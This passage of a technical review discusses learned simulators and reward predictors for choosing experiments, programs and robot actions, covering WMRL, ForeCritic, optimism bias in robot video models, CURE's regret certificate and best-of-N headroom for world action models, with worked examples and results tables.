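Lin and colleagues then ran the proposals on tasks they had kept out of training. Some tasks involved autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, and others diffusion models, which fill in masked text. The table gives the average improvement in text prediction, in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

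| Proposer | Real experiments used | Gain, autoregressive | Harmful proposals, autoregressive (%) | Gain, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | -7.9 | 70.4 | -4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 300 | 4.0 | 40.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6-sol | 0 | 6.5 | 52.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6-sol | 300 | 6.2 | 29.6 | 4.9 |
| LM2LM | 200 | 17.1 | 39.2 | 7.1 |

LM2LM's proposer ended up better on average than GPT-6-sol, which supplied its rewards. But on autoregressive models, it beat GPT-6-sol with 300 records in only 52% of the test cases, and most of its advantage came from the Qwen3 family. It did worse in all 17 NanoChat cases.

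To test the selection rule, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer with the same number of real runs, but chose at random which proposals to run. Its average gain was 10.8, compared with 17.1 for LM2LM. The gap is weaker evidence for running the top-rated proposals than it appears, because the OLMo family of models accounts for all of it. In the other families combined, random selection did about as well. For OLMo, the random batch included a change to the attention mechanism that happened to help on one training task. The predictor began to reward this change, which came to make up 53% of the proposals on the OLMo test tasks, where it hurt performance on average. A top-rated proposal could also succeed on one task and make the predictor's estimates worse on others, so correcting the predictor from a single run is risky under either rule.

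### Rescaling the predictions instead

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, correct the predicted rewards without changing the predictor. Their method, WMRL, trains agents to write programs for Kaggle machine-learning competitions. A frozen copy of the agent's original model predicts each program's score. The system also runs the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts, which gives pairs of predicted scores $\hat r_j$ and real scores $r_j$. It then fits

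$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_j (f(\hat r_j)-r_j)^2,$$

where $f$ must never decrease as the predicted score increases. Training uses $\hat f(\hat r)$ in place of $\hat r$.

This corrects predictions that are generally too high, but it can't reverse a wrong ranking, because $\hat r_A > \hat r_B$ implies $\hat f(\hat r_A) \ge \hat f(\hat r_B)$. Suppose the predictor gives program A 0.8 and program B 0.6, while their real scores are 0.3 and 0.5. Fitted to these two pairs alone, the mapping assigns 0.4 to both, and it can't do better than this tie. WMRL refits the mapping as real scores arrive, but each new fit has the same limitation. LM2LM's records can change the order because the predictor reads what was tried as well as how it scored.

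The convergence proof in Yang and colleagues' paper excludes this problem by assuming that the predictor's systematic error depends only on a program's real score and never makes the average prediction higher for a worse program than for a better one. The overrated NanoChat change would violate that assumption.

WMRL's second safeguard gives real runs more weight when their scores differ from the rescaled predictions. Yang and colleagues say that training then falls back towards ordinary training on real scores. But they cap the weight at four times the normal one. If one of the eight groups in a training step is real, it gets at most 4/11 of the total weight, so predictions still carry most of it.

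On 14 new competitions, a 9-billion-parameter agent trained with WMRL reached an average leaderboard percentile of 21.6 using 349 GPU-hours. Training entirely on real scores reached 18.8 using 1,174 GPU-hours, and training on predictions alone reached 16.1 using 330. Mixing real and predicted scores without either correction gave 16.8, and adding only the mapping raised this to 19.4. The mapping doesn't reorder predictions, but it can help by shrinking differences between them that don't correspond to real differences. WMRL's lead over training on real scores is harder to explain, because the theory implies only that both reach the same optimum. Some of the lead may be luck, since the test covered only 14 competitions.

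### Predicting only the reward

An agent may be able to choose the best program without simulating how each one runs. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) compares two ways of choosing. A world-model selector generates an imagined outcome for the candidates, then chooses based on it. A World Reward Model estimates each candidate's reward, or its probability of winning, directly from the task and candidates.

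Let $X$ be the task and the candidates, $Q_k(X)$ the expected reward of candidate $k$, and $\pi_k(X)$ the probability that the selector picks it. The selector's expected reward is then

$$\sum_k \pi_k(X)\,Q_k(X) \;\le\; \max_k Q_k(X).$$

A perfect World Reward Model always attains the right-hand side. The proof assumes that, given $X$, the imagined outcome is independent of the real one. This assumption holds for a model of any size and any amount of reasoning, because the model generates the imagined outcome without running anything. It fails if the agent trains a candidate on a small part of the data, which is a real experiment.

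Suppose program A always scores 0.6, while program B scores 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. B's expected score is 0.48, so A is better. If an agent has a perfect simulator but simulates each program only once, it sees B score 0.9 in 40% of cases and picks B in those cases. Its average score is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.552$, although it expects 0.72. An agent that estimates the expected rewards correctly always picks A and gets 0.6.

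Averaging more rollouts reduces this problem. The agent picks B 32% of the time with five rollouts of each program, and about 3% of the time with 25. The objection is therefore weaker against agents such as WebDreamer, which average several rollouts, than against agents that rely on one.

If the simulator is systematically wrong, averaging over more rollouts can make the choice worse. In an example from Lee and colleagues, program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each run's log records whether the program succeeded, along with ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries that are "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. The simulator can use only one probability per program for all eleven entries. The best fit to the whole log is 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so the simulator wrongly predicts that B succeeds more often. With one rollout per program and ties broken at random, the agent picks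 B 84% of the time, and with many rollouts it picks B almost every time. Real language models don't have this restriction, but most of their training can still go toward predicting details that don't affect the decision. Chae and colleagues' web simulator did worst when it had to write out the whole next page.

The theorem compares simulators with a perfect direct selector, so it doesn't show that a trained World Reward Model will beat a trained simulator. Lee and colleagues also prove that each kind of selector can reproduce the other's decisions. Which kind comes closer to the limit in practice is an empirical question.

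### ForeCritic's results

Lee and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter World Reward Model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real test scores were known. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before this training. Accuracy was 71.5% when neither program had appeared in the training data, though their tasks had. General-purpose language models, most of which reasoned about the programs first, were right 53% to 62% of the time.

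These results don't show that imagining outcomes was the problem. ForeCritic had the same inputs before and after training, and its accuracy shows that the theorem's limit is at least 79.4% on these pairs. The general-purpose models scored far below that, so the limit can't explain their errors, and they also lacked ForeCritic's training on real results. A fairer test would train a simulator on the same 5,000 pairs.

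Lee and colleagues also put ForeCritic into three research agents. In two of them, it replaced all real runs until the final program, and in the third it replaced a language-model judge. The agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. Average scores barely changed in the first two (0.600 to 0.599 and 0.616 to 0.609) and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 in the third. A selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the average for all three. But these results come from one run per task on ten tasks, and the averages mix different metrics, including some where a lower score is better.

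ForeCritic also predicts which program will score higher, but not by how much. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one program always scores 0.6 and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. A perfect predictor of winners would choose the second program because it wins more often, even though its expected score is about 0.31. Avoiding this error requires a World Reward Model that estimates the reward itself.

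### What an imagined outcome is still good for

ForeCritic outputs only a single probability, which doesn't explain the mistake when it picks the wrong program. A more detailed prediction can show which assumption failed. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) used such predictions in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* to improve the software around a language model. Before each change, a coding agent writes down which tasks it expects the change to improve and why. Afterwards, it compares this prediction with the results and revises a document of beliefs about what works.

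In one case, the agent predicted that summarizing long histories before answering would help on tasks where evidence was buried. The change fixed five tasks and broke four. The total score would have shown almost no effect, but the comparison showed that the summaries helped as predicted and also overwrote answers that were already correct. The agent then used summaries only when there was no usable answer. Five more tasks passed, no additional tasks failed, and the success rate rose from 45% to 57.5%. Across five benchmarks, agents with the document scored 2 to 15 percentage points higher on new tasks than agents without it.

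The agent could select experiments with a World Reward Model and still get this benefit by writing detailed predictions only for those it is about to run. But imagined outcomes are also useful before a run, because a scorer can rate them against a new goal. If a researcher decides that memory use matters as well as accuracy, a simulator that predicts both can still be used with a different scorer, whereas ForeCritic would need new training labels.

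## Robot actions chosen from generated video

A robot that plans with generated video runs the same loop as WebDreamer, with video clips in place of page descriptions. The generator takes the current camera image and a candidate action sequence, and produces a clip of the predicted result. A scorer estimates from each clip whether the task would succeed, and the robot executes the action sequence whose clip scores highest. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) calls this action-guided visual planning.

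In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five versions of a control policy each propose a short sequence of movements. DreamDojo, a video model for robots, generates a clip for each sequence, and a trained network rates the clips. The robot executes the full sequence with the highest-rated clip, then takes a new image and repeats the process. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, to rate each clip for task success, physical realism, and how faithfully it shows the robot's contact with objects.

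The clips are useful only if they correctly reflect the robot's action. *Learning What Actions Change* reports that extra training made DreamDojo's clips follow the actions more closely. With the same proposer and scorer, this training raised success on the ALOHA-2 robot by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

### Testing whether a clip follows the action

In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of video models on tasks such as putting fruit on a rack. Six configurations received commands for the robot's joints, and six received a written instruction. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, classified each clip as a success or failure based on 16 frames. But the actions came mostly from successful demonstrations, so a video model could score well by always showing success, whatever the action.

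To detect this, the researchers altered successful actions so that they should fail, and kept the starting image the same. One alteration halves the commands that close the hand, so the object should slip. Another releases the object while the arm is still carrying it. Others tilt the wrist, shake the arms or make the arm overshoot. Text-driven models received a description of the failure instead. Optimism bias is the share of failing actions for which the clip shows success:

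$$\mathrm{OB} = \Pr(\text{clip shows success} \mid \text{the action really fails}).$$

A generated clip can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. In one real recording, a humanoid robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The instruction to Wan2.2, an open text-driven video generator, stated that the attempt failed, but the generated clip shows the robot lifting the carton cleanly. An automatic check for distorted or vanishing objects passed all 16 frames, and a scorer that checks whether the carton was lifted would give the clip full marks. Because Wan2.2 received words rather than joint commands, the error is a mismatch with the stated outcome, which is different from misjudging the force of a grip.

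The table gives results for eight of the configurations. GR1 marks extra training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Tasks completed, ordinary actions (%) | Optimism bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | joint commands | 14 | 51.3 |
| DreamDojo 14B | joint commands | 18 | 87.2 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | joint commands | 92 | 76.9 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | joint commands | 92 | 87.2 |
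| Wan2.1 14B | text | 58 | 12.8 |
| Wan2.2 5B | text | 92 | 43.6 |
| Happy Horse | text | 96 | 43.6 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100 | 64.1 |

The other four configurations had rates between 53.8% and 84.6%, so the bias exceeded 50% in nine of the 12.

The automatic judge behind these rates compared late frames of the ordinary clip and the altered one, and recorded bias if the object was in much the same place and state in most of those frames. It did not check whether the altered clip showed success, so two clips that both show failure count as optimism. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so its 87.2% bias rate probably means that its clips barely respond to the action.

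Human raters judged success directly, on about 30 clips per model. They saw false successes in 60% of the altered clips from a 2B DreamDojo model, 38% of those from Happy Horse and none of those from Wan2.1. In at least one case, Wan2.1 produced no false success only because its ordinary clip had failed too. The paper reports some human ratings inconsistently, giving Happy Horse's optimism bias as 62.1% in one place and 35.7% in another.

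MiraBench assumes that the altered actions fail, but nobody executed them. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same six kinds of alteration, at five strengths, to the actions of a simulated robot arm and executed the altered sequences. Only 484 of 1,680 sequences failed, and even at full strength, fewer than half did (158 of 336). The robot and settings were different, so these rates don't apply directly to MiraBench. Still, some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as optimism may have been correct.

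### Why failing actions look successful

Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to training footage that consists mostly of successes. If nearly every recording of a hand reaching for a carton ends with the carton in the air, the starting image alone is enough to predict the ending. With $o$ for the starting image, $a$ for the action and $v$ for the clip, they write

$$p(v \mid o,a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o,a).$$

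The first factor gives more weight to whatever usually follows such an image, and the second adjusts for the action. When the second factor is weak, a bad action hardly changes the clip.

The DreamDojo results fit this account. Extra training on GR-1 recordings raised the 2B model's completion rate from 14% to 92%, but its optimism bias also rose, from 51.3% to 76.9%. Adding parameters doesn't make up for the missing failures, since the bias was higher at 14B than at 2B in all three pairs of models that MiraBench compares, although in one pair by only two points.

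Xu and colleagues argue that a model can fit the training data while ignoring the action. Suppose every scene $x$ in the training set appears with just one action, $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$, the predictor $h(x) = f(x,\pi(x))$ fits the data exactly as well without taking the action as an input. The training data therefore don't favor $f$ over $h$, but the argument doesn't show that trained networks end up like $h$.

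They also altered successful demonstrations, executed them, and kept both the failures and those that still succeeded as training examples. They used these to train Cosmos Policy, a world action model, which produces an action sequence together with a prediction of the scene that follows. Cosmos Policy also outputs a value that estimates how well the action will turn out. After further training on ordinary data, 80% of failing actions still had a value above 0.5. With the new examples, the share fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs.

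When the number of failures was equal, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, compared with only 0.014 for training on failures the robot had produced by itself. An altered demonstration matches a successful one until the change, which may make the effect of the action easier to learn, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

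Robot video models also struggle to predict how objects move. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five models. The best had an error only 10.4% lower than repeating the first frame would give, and two had higher errors than that baseline. The researchers also found that models learn how an object responds to touch from failed contact, and how it stays in a grip from successful holding.

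### Optimism about every action or only some

In the earlier ten-button example, overrating every button equally didn't change the agent's choice, but overrating one bad button led the agent to pick it. A video model can also predict success for every action. If three grasps have success rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and the simulator predicts 0.95 for all of them, the robot has to pick at random, and its success rate is on average 0.33 lower than if it had picked the best grasp. An optimism-bias rate can't distinguish these three cases, because it is calculated only from failing actions and doesn't include a comparison between candidates.

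Before the new training, Cosmos Policy barely distinguished successful actions from failing ones. It gave successful actions an average value of 0.603 and failing ones 0.601, and it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 49.7% of the time.

Making the model less optimistic doesn't necessarily help the robot choose better actions. Training on the robot's own failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts. On a set of longer tasks, the original model gave values above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failing actions, but also to only 0.3% of successful ones. Even after their more effective training, Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from letting the model choose the best of several actions.

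### A bound on regret

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* uses the difference between error shared across actions and error specific to one action to test when to act on a generated clip. The test is part of a method called CURE (certify, upweight, rollout, explore). CURE's planner weighs an action's predicted value against how common the action is in the training data.

Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the true value of action $a$ in scene $x$, and $a^*(x)$ the best action there. A planner $\pi$ picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. Its regret, averaged over scenes, is

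$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = E_x\Big[\mu(x,a^*(x)) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big].$$

The method measures support by comparing the planner's policy $\pi$ with $\pi_b$, the policy the robot followed while recording the training clips. The ratio $\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$ is large when the planner often picks actions that are rare in the data.

To measure error, it takes the difference between true and predicted value, $\delta = \mu - \hat u$, and subtracts the average of $\delta$ over the actions in each scene. The root mean square of what remains, over the training data, is $\varepsilon$. A simulator that overrates every action by 0.2 therefore has an $\varepsilon$ of zero. The bound, which the paper takes from Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, is

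$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi \rVert \;+\; E_x\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ always takes the best action, $\hat u_\pi$ is the planner's average predicted value, and the double bars denote a root mean square over the training data. In words, regret is at most the simulator's error about the differences between actions, multiplied by how far the planner departs from the ideal one on poorly covered actions, plus any predicted value that the planner gives up. For a planner that always takes the highest prediction, the last term is zero or negative.

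The proof starts from $\mu = \hat u + \delta$, which makes regret equal to a gap in predicted value plus a gap in error. Each planner's probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the scene's average error leaves the error gap unchanged. We can then use the ratios $\alpha$ to write the error gap as an average over the training data, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by the product above.

### The certificate

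Nobody can compute this bound for a real planner, since $\pi^*$ is unknown. The certificate instead compares the planner with each fixed action $b$:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = E_x\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert.$$

The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over $b$. The second is how much of that advantage could come from error and poor support, calculated from estimates of the true quantities. A planner passes if the result stays above $-\tau$ for every $b$, where $\tau$ is the loss the user will tolerate. For a single decision, the same formula applies without the average over scenes.

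Suppose a robot can push a block left or right. Based on the generated clips, pushing left has a value of 0.9 and pushing right has a value of 0.4, so the planner chooses left. The estimated error is 0.1. If 80% of the training clips show left pushes and 20% show right pushes, the distance between the ratios is $\sqrt{1/0.8 + 1/0.2} = 2.5$. The certificate is the difference between the two values minus the error times this distance, or $0.5 - 0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.25$, and the decision passes. If only 1% of the training clips show right pushes, the distance is about 10 and the certificate is about $-0.5$, so pushing right could be better by as much as 0.5, even though the generated clips are the same. Adding 0.3 to both predicted values would not change either result.

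Passing the test for a whole planner is a fairly weak guarantee. Suppose pushing left is correct in half the scenes and pushing right is correct in the other half, and a correct push scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A planner that flips a coin averages 0.5, the same as always pushing in one direction, so it can pass the test even though the ideal planner averages 1. The test for single decisions avoids this problem, but it compares the planner only with actions that have enough support. Its guarantee presumably requires the best action to be one of them.

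### Low regret without good video

The experiments used five settings. In one, a simulated ball is kicked towards a goal line in a gusty wind. In two others, a simulated arm pushes a block or reaches for a point. The last two use Language-Table, in which a robot pushes blocks around a table, one in simulation and one in real recordings. The researchers controlled support by varying the share of training clips in which the robot departed from its default action, using 25%, 5% or 0.5%. The main simulator was a small video generator with 28 million parameters. Regret is scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

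In simulated Language-Table, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. For the arm that pushes a block, the figures were 0.07 and 0.38. With CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained generator, decisions that passed also had lower regret, at 0.016 compared with 0.245 for the others.

Some of the certificate's success comes from distinguishing well-trained simulators from badly trained ones. It passed 37% of decisions at the highest level of support and 4% at the lowest. Its rank correlation with regret was -0.67 over all decisions in simulated Language-Table, but -0.40 among decisions from any one simulator. The second figure is more relevant to a robot that has only one simulator.

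Better video quality did not lead to better decisions. Within one simulator, the correlation between regret and PSNR, which measures how closely a clip matches the real one pixel by pixel, was about -0.03. The 22% of decisions with the best PSNR had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The same was true across simulators. The ordinary simulator scored 22 on a standard measure of realism where lower is better, and CURE's scored 80, but the ordinary one led to 3.1 times as much regret. In one example, a sharp clip that showed the tip of the arm reaching its target led to a wrong action, while a clip with a blurred arm led to the best one. The planner needs only the final position of the tip, which takes up very few pixels.

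Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested whether visual scores could help a robot choose actions. Cosmos Policy proposed four actions at each decision in a simulated kitchen, and the robot executed the one whose predicted image scored best. Without this selection, the robot succeeded 65.9% of the time. Selecting with each of 11 scores for sharpness, beauty, stability and similar visual qualities gave success rates from 64.7% to 66.7%, and a score for physical plausibility gave 64.3%. Scores designed for video were at a disadvantage because Cosmos Policy predicts one future moment, not a full clip. The possible gain was also small, since in a separate test on four of the tasks, always choosing the best of four actions would have added fewer than four percentage points.

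The evidence for the certificate also has limits. The planner chose one action from a fixed set and followed it for the whole clip, which is far simpler than refining a long sequence of movements. Four of the five settings were simulated. In the real recordings, the outcomes of actions the robot hadn't taken were unknown, so a separate model estimated them.

The error term $\hat\varepsilon$ is also an estimate, and it is hardest to estimate for rare actions, where it matters most. If right pushes make up 1% of the data, 300 validation clips contain about three of them. The method also assumes the scorer is accurate, so the certificate can't show whether the scorer would misjudge a real clip of the outcome.

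### Reweighting, more rollouts and new clips

CURE has three remedies for decisions that fail. Reweighting gives rare actions more weight, up to a cap, to train the simulator as though every action were equally common. A second stage shifts the weight towards the actions the planner takes. Extra rollouts average the predicted values from several clips of the same action. Exploration has the robot execute actions that the training data covers poorly and adds the recordings to that data. The table gives regret averaged over four settings, leaving out the arm that reaches for a point.

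| Method | 0.5% other actions | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Reweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| New clips only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Reweighting needs at least a few examples. In simulated Language-Table with 5% other actions, reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and the second stage cut it further to 0.14. With 0.5%, regret stayed above 0.7 regardless of the weights. Large weights on a few clips also make training noisier. For the arm that pushes a block, reweighting increased regret at both higher levels of support, which partly explains its poor average in the table. CURE avoids such increases by keeping the ordinary simulator when it does better on validation clips.

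As with language models, more rollouts reduce only the random part of the error. In simulated Language-Table, increasing the rollouts per action from 1 to 16 cut the reweighted simulator's regret from 0.17 to 0.12 with 5% other actions. With 0.5% other actions, regret stayed above 0.68 because the clips showed the same wrong outcome.

In the lowest-support setting, new clips helped most, and the robot's choice of actions mattered. CURE sets a target minimum number of clips for each action. With 10 actions and a cap of 20 on the weights, each action should make up at least $1/(10 \times 20)$, or 0.5%, of the data. An action that appears 10 times in 10,000 clips is 40 short of the minimum of 50. In simulated Language-Table, 300 clips collected this way cut regret from 0.73 to about 0.3. The same number of clips from the original policy cut it to 0.38, and executing the top-rated action in each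 scene cut it to 0.34.

That last result is a reason for caution about running the top-rated experiments, a rule that worked for LM2LM but could miss good experiments that its predictor underrated. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE here (0.31), since nearly every action lacked data. When the researchers had to divide clips among simulators with different levels of support, an even split needed 900 clips to reach the regret that CURE reached with 600. Both methods require the robot to carry out actions whose results the simulator can't yet predict, so collecting clips this way is least suitable where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous.

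## How much a robot can gain by choosing among imagined futures

A robot that picks the best of several imagined futures can gain only as much as its candidates really differ. If all of them would succeed, or all would fail, even a perfect simulator and scorer can't improve the result. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, measured this limit, which they call selectable headroom. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the robot completes its task if it starts with candidate $c$ and then follows its usual policy. With $N$ candidates, the headroom is

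$$\max_c p_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c p_c.$$

If three candidates succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the headroom is 20 points, the difference between the best candidate's 80% and the average of 60%.

Most of the measurements concern Cosmos Policy, the world action model that also outputs a value for each action. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which introduced the model, it plans by best-of-N, choosing the action whose predicted scene has the highest value. On two difficult tasks for a real two-armed robot, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. The model first needed further training on 648 earlier attempts, including failures. Without that training, it could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag.

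### Luck in the usual measurement

Yuan and colleagues estimated how much Cosmos Policy could gain in a simulated kitchen by choosing better among its candidate actions. They executed each of 16 candidates once from the same saved state of the physics engine, then let the policy finish the episode. A random candidate succeeded 68.9% of the time. Choosing a successful candidate whenever one existed raised the success rate to 79.2%, an apparent gain of 10.3 points. All of the gain came from 6 of the 48 decisions, the only ones where some candidates succeeded and others failed.

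Running each candidate only once doesn't separate quality from luck. A candidate covers only the next 16 steps, and the policy samples later movements at random, so a candidate may succeed because of a lucky grasp much later. Suppose 16 candidates each succeed 10% of the time, independently. At least one succeeds in 81% of trials, which looks like a gain of 71 points although the headroom is zero. With four candidates, the apparent gain is 24 points. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here it occurs without a learned simulator, because the physics engine executes every candidate.

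### The two estimates worked by hand

Running the rest of the episode several times for each candidate helps separate the candidate's quality from luck. Each pool in the table has four candidates with four runs each, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure.

| Candidate | Pool 1, runs 1 to 4 | Pool 2, runs 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 |
| B | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| C | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
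| D | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

The single-run estimate is the best outcome in each run minus the average outcome. Every run contains a success and half the candidates succeed, so the estimate is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for both pools.

The held-out estimate is computed by choosing a candidate using three runs, scoring it on the fourth, and repeating this with each run held out in turn. In pool 1, whichever run is held out, A has the best record in the other three and succeeds in the held-out one, so the estimate is again 0.5.

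In pool 2, A and B tie for the best record when run 1 or run 2 is held out. Both succeed in the held-out run, which is 0.5 above average. With run 3 held out, B has the best record but fails run 3. With run 4 held out, A has the best record but fails run 4. Each failure is 0.5 below average, so the four differences average to zero.

In symbols, let $Y_{cj}$ be the outcome of candidate $c$ in run $j$, with $J$ runs in total, and let $B_j$ be the candidates with the best record in all runs except $j$. The two estimates are

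$$O^{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j\Big[\max_c Y_{cj} - \operatorname{mean}_c Y_{cj}\Big], \qquad O^{\text{held-out}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{c\in B_j} Y_{cj} - \operatorname{mean}_c Y_{cj}\Big].$$

The single-run estimate is the same for the pools because it depends only on how many candidates succeed in each run, not on which ones. The held-out estimate tends to be too low because three runs are too few to pick the best candidate reliably. Using all the runs both to choose the best candidate and to score it tends to give too high an estimate (0.25 for pool 2). Averaged over many decisions, these last two estimates bracket the true headroom.

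### What repeated runs showed

Gao and colleagues applied this method to four world action models: Cosmos Policy, Flex-π, Fast-WAM and Streaming-WAM. They used two benchmarks, RoboCasa (the simulated kitchen) and LIBERO-Plus, where they varied the positions of objects or the robot's starting pose. They ran over 100,000 rollouts from saved states. They registered 24 tests before collecting the data, and 16 came out as predicted.

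On three kitchen tasks, they first reproduced the earlier result, an apparent gain of 12.3 points with one run per candidate. They then ran each of the 16 candidates four more times. These runs gave a single-run estimate of 10.2 points and a held-out estimate of 0.9 (95% confidence interval -0.1 to 2.3). As the number of candidates grew, the single-run estimate kept rising, while the held-out estimate stayed near zero.

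The true headroom is probably somewhat above 0.9 points, given the bias of the held-out estimate. To narrow the range, Gao and colleagues ran each candidate 17 times on LIBERO-Plus with three of the models. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Single-run estimate | Held-out estimate (tends low) | Same-run estimate (tends high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 7.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
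| Flex-π | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 6.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Ordinary samples therefore offer some headroom, but only about a quarter to two-thirds of what single runs suggest.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, a separate audit of Cosmos Policy in the kitchen. They ran eight candidates twice at each of 263 decisions. Choosing and scoring candidates on the same runs gave a gain of 7.1 points. Scoring them on held-out runs gave a gain of 1.4 points, with an interval that included zero. Choosing by the model's own value estimates was 1.7 points worse than choosing at random.

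They also found a bug that silently corrupted the camera images. It affected under 1% of episodes when the policy acted directly, but up to 65% in one planning setup that used much more computation. Researchers who don't check for such a bug when comparing the two could mistake its effects for those of planning. Gao and colleagues found a similar fault and checked every rollout for it.

Even if better choices could help only a little at each decision, they may help more over a whole episode, because the robot chooses many times. Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026) report such gains in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, using only four ordinary samples. Their selector, WISE, adds three scores: whether the movements are smooth and within the robot's limits, whether they match the motion in the imagined video, and how much progress the last imagined frame shows.

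WISE raised DreamZero's success rate on the LIBERO benchmark from 75.1% to 78.3% over 2,000 episodes. It raised Cosmos 3 Edge's success rate on the RoboLab benchmark from 6% to 24%, but over only 50 episodes, from 3 successes to 12. These models may also produce more varied samples than the ones Gao and colleagues tested.

### Making the candidates differ

In the kitchen, ordinary samples from Cosmos Policy moved the robot's hand to almost the same place, with positions typically differing by only 0.15 to 0.35 cm after 16 steps. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations, so it probably gives most of its probability to one familiar movement in each scene. If that movement misses the stove knob by 5 cm, sixteen samples will probably all miss. Samples may differ more in tasks with several good ways to proceed, such as collecting scattered candies, which was one of the two tasks where planning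 helped the real robot.

More varied movements aren't enough, though. Gao and colleagues increased the sampling randomness on one task and found no more headroom. Liu and colleagues found that the candidates varied measurably at every decision, and at least as much when all the outcomes were the same. Yuan and colleagues picked the four or eight most widely spaced of 32 candidates, but these included a success no more often than the first four or eight did.

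Gao and colleagues instead deliberately shifted the policy's own movement left, right, forwards, backwards, up or down, leaving the hand's orientation and the gripper commands unchanged. In the kitchen, the shifts moved the hand by about 2, 5 or 10 cm. The six shifted movements and the original gave seven candidates for each shift size.

These candidates really differed in quality. Across the four models, 67% to 95% of the single-run gain remained on held-out runs, compared with at most 22% for ordinary samples on the same test. In most settings, choosing the candidate that did best on its other runs beat the policy's own movement by 4.5 to 16 points.

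Most shifts lowered the success rate, however. For the largest shifts, the average rate was 7 to 14 points below the original candidate's. Nearly all the gain came from decisions where the original tended to fail, and the best direction to shift depended on the scene. A poor scorer therefore does more harm when choosing among shifted candidates than among near-identical samples, where a bad choice makes little difference.

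### When the scorer misses what the simulator predicts

Gao and colleagues further trained Cosmos Policy's value head, the part of the network that outputs the value, on 1,200 attempts by the policy. After this training, it ranked a state that led to success above one that led to failure about 90% of the time. But its ratings of candidates for the same decision had almost no relation to the outcomes. On LIBERO-Plus, choosing by value among displaced candidates lowered success by 9.6 points, slightly more than choosing at random did.

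Gao and colleagues tested whether the imagined futures were at fault by fitting a linear readout, a weighted sum that predicts a candidate's outcome from the model's internal representation of the future scene. They fitted one version to imagined scenes and another to the real scenes that followed. Averaged over eleven kitchen conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.19 for the readout fitted to imagined scenes, 0.15 for the one fitted to real scenes and 0.01 for the value head.

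The imagined futures ranked candidates about as well as the real ones did. The test can't rule out that they were slightly worse, because the researchers had counted differences of up to 0.15 as equal, which is a wide margin when the correlations are near 0.2. But the value head did no better with real scenes than with imagined ones, so bad predictions alone can't explain its failure, and a more accurate video generator would probably not have fixed it.

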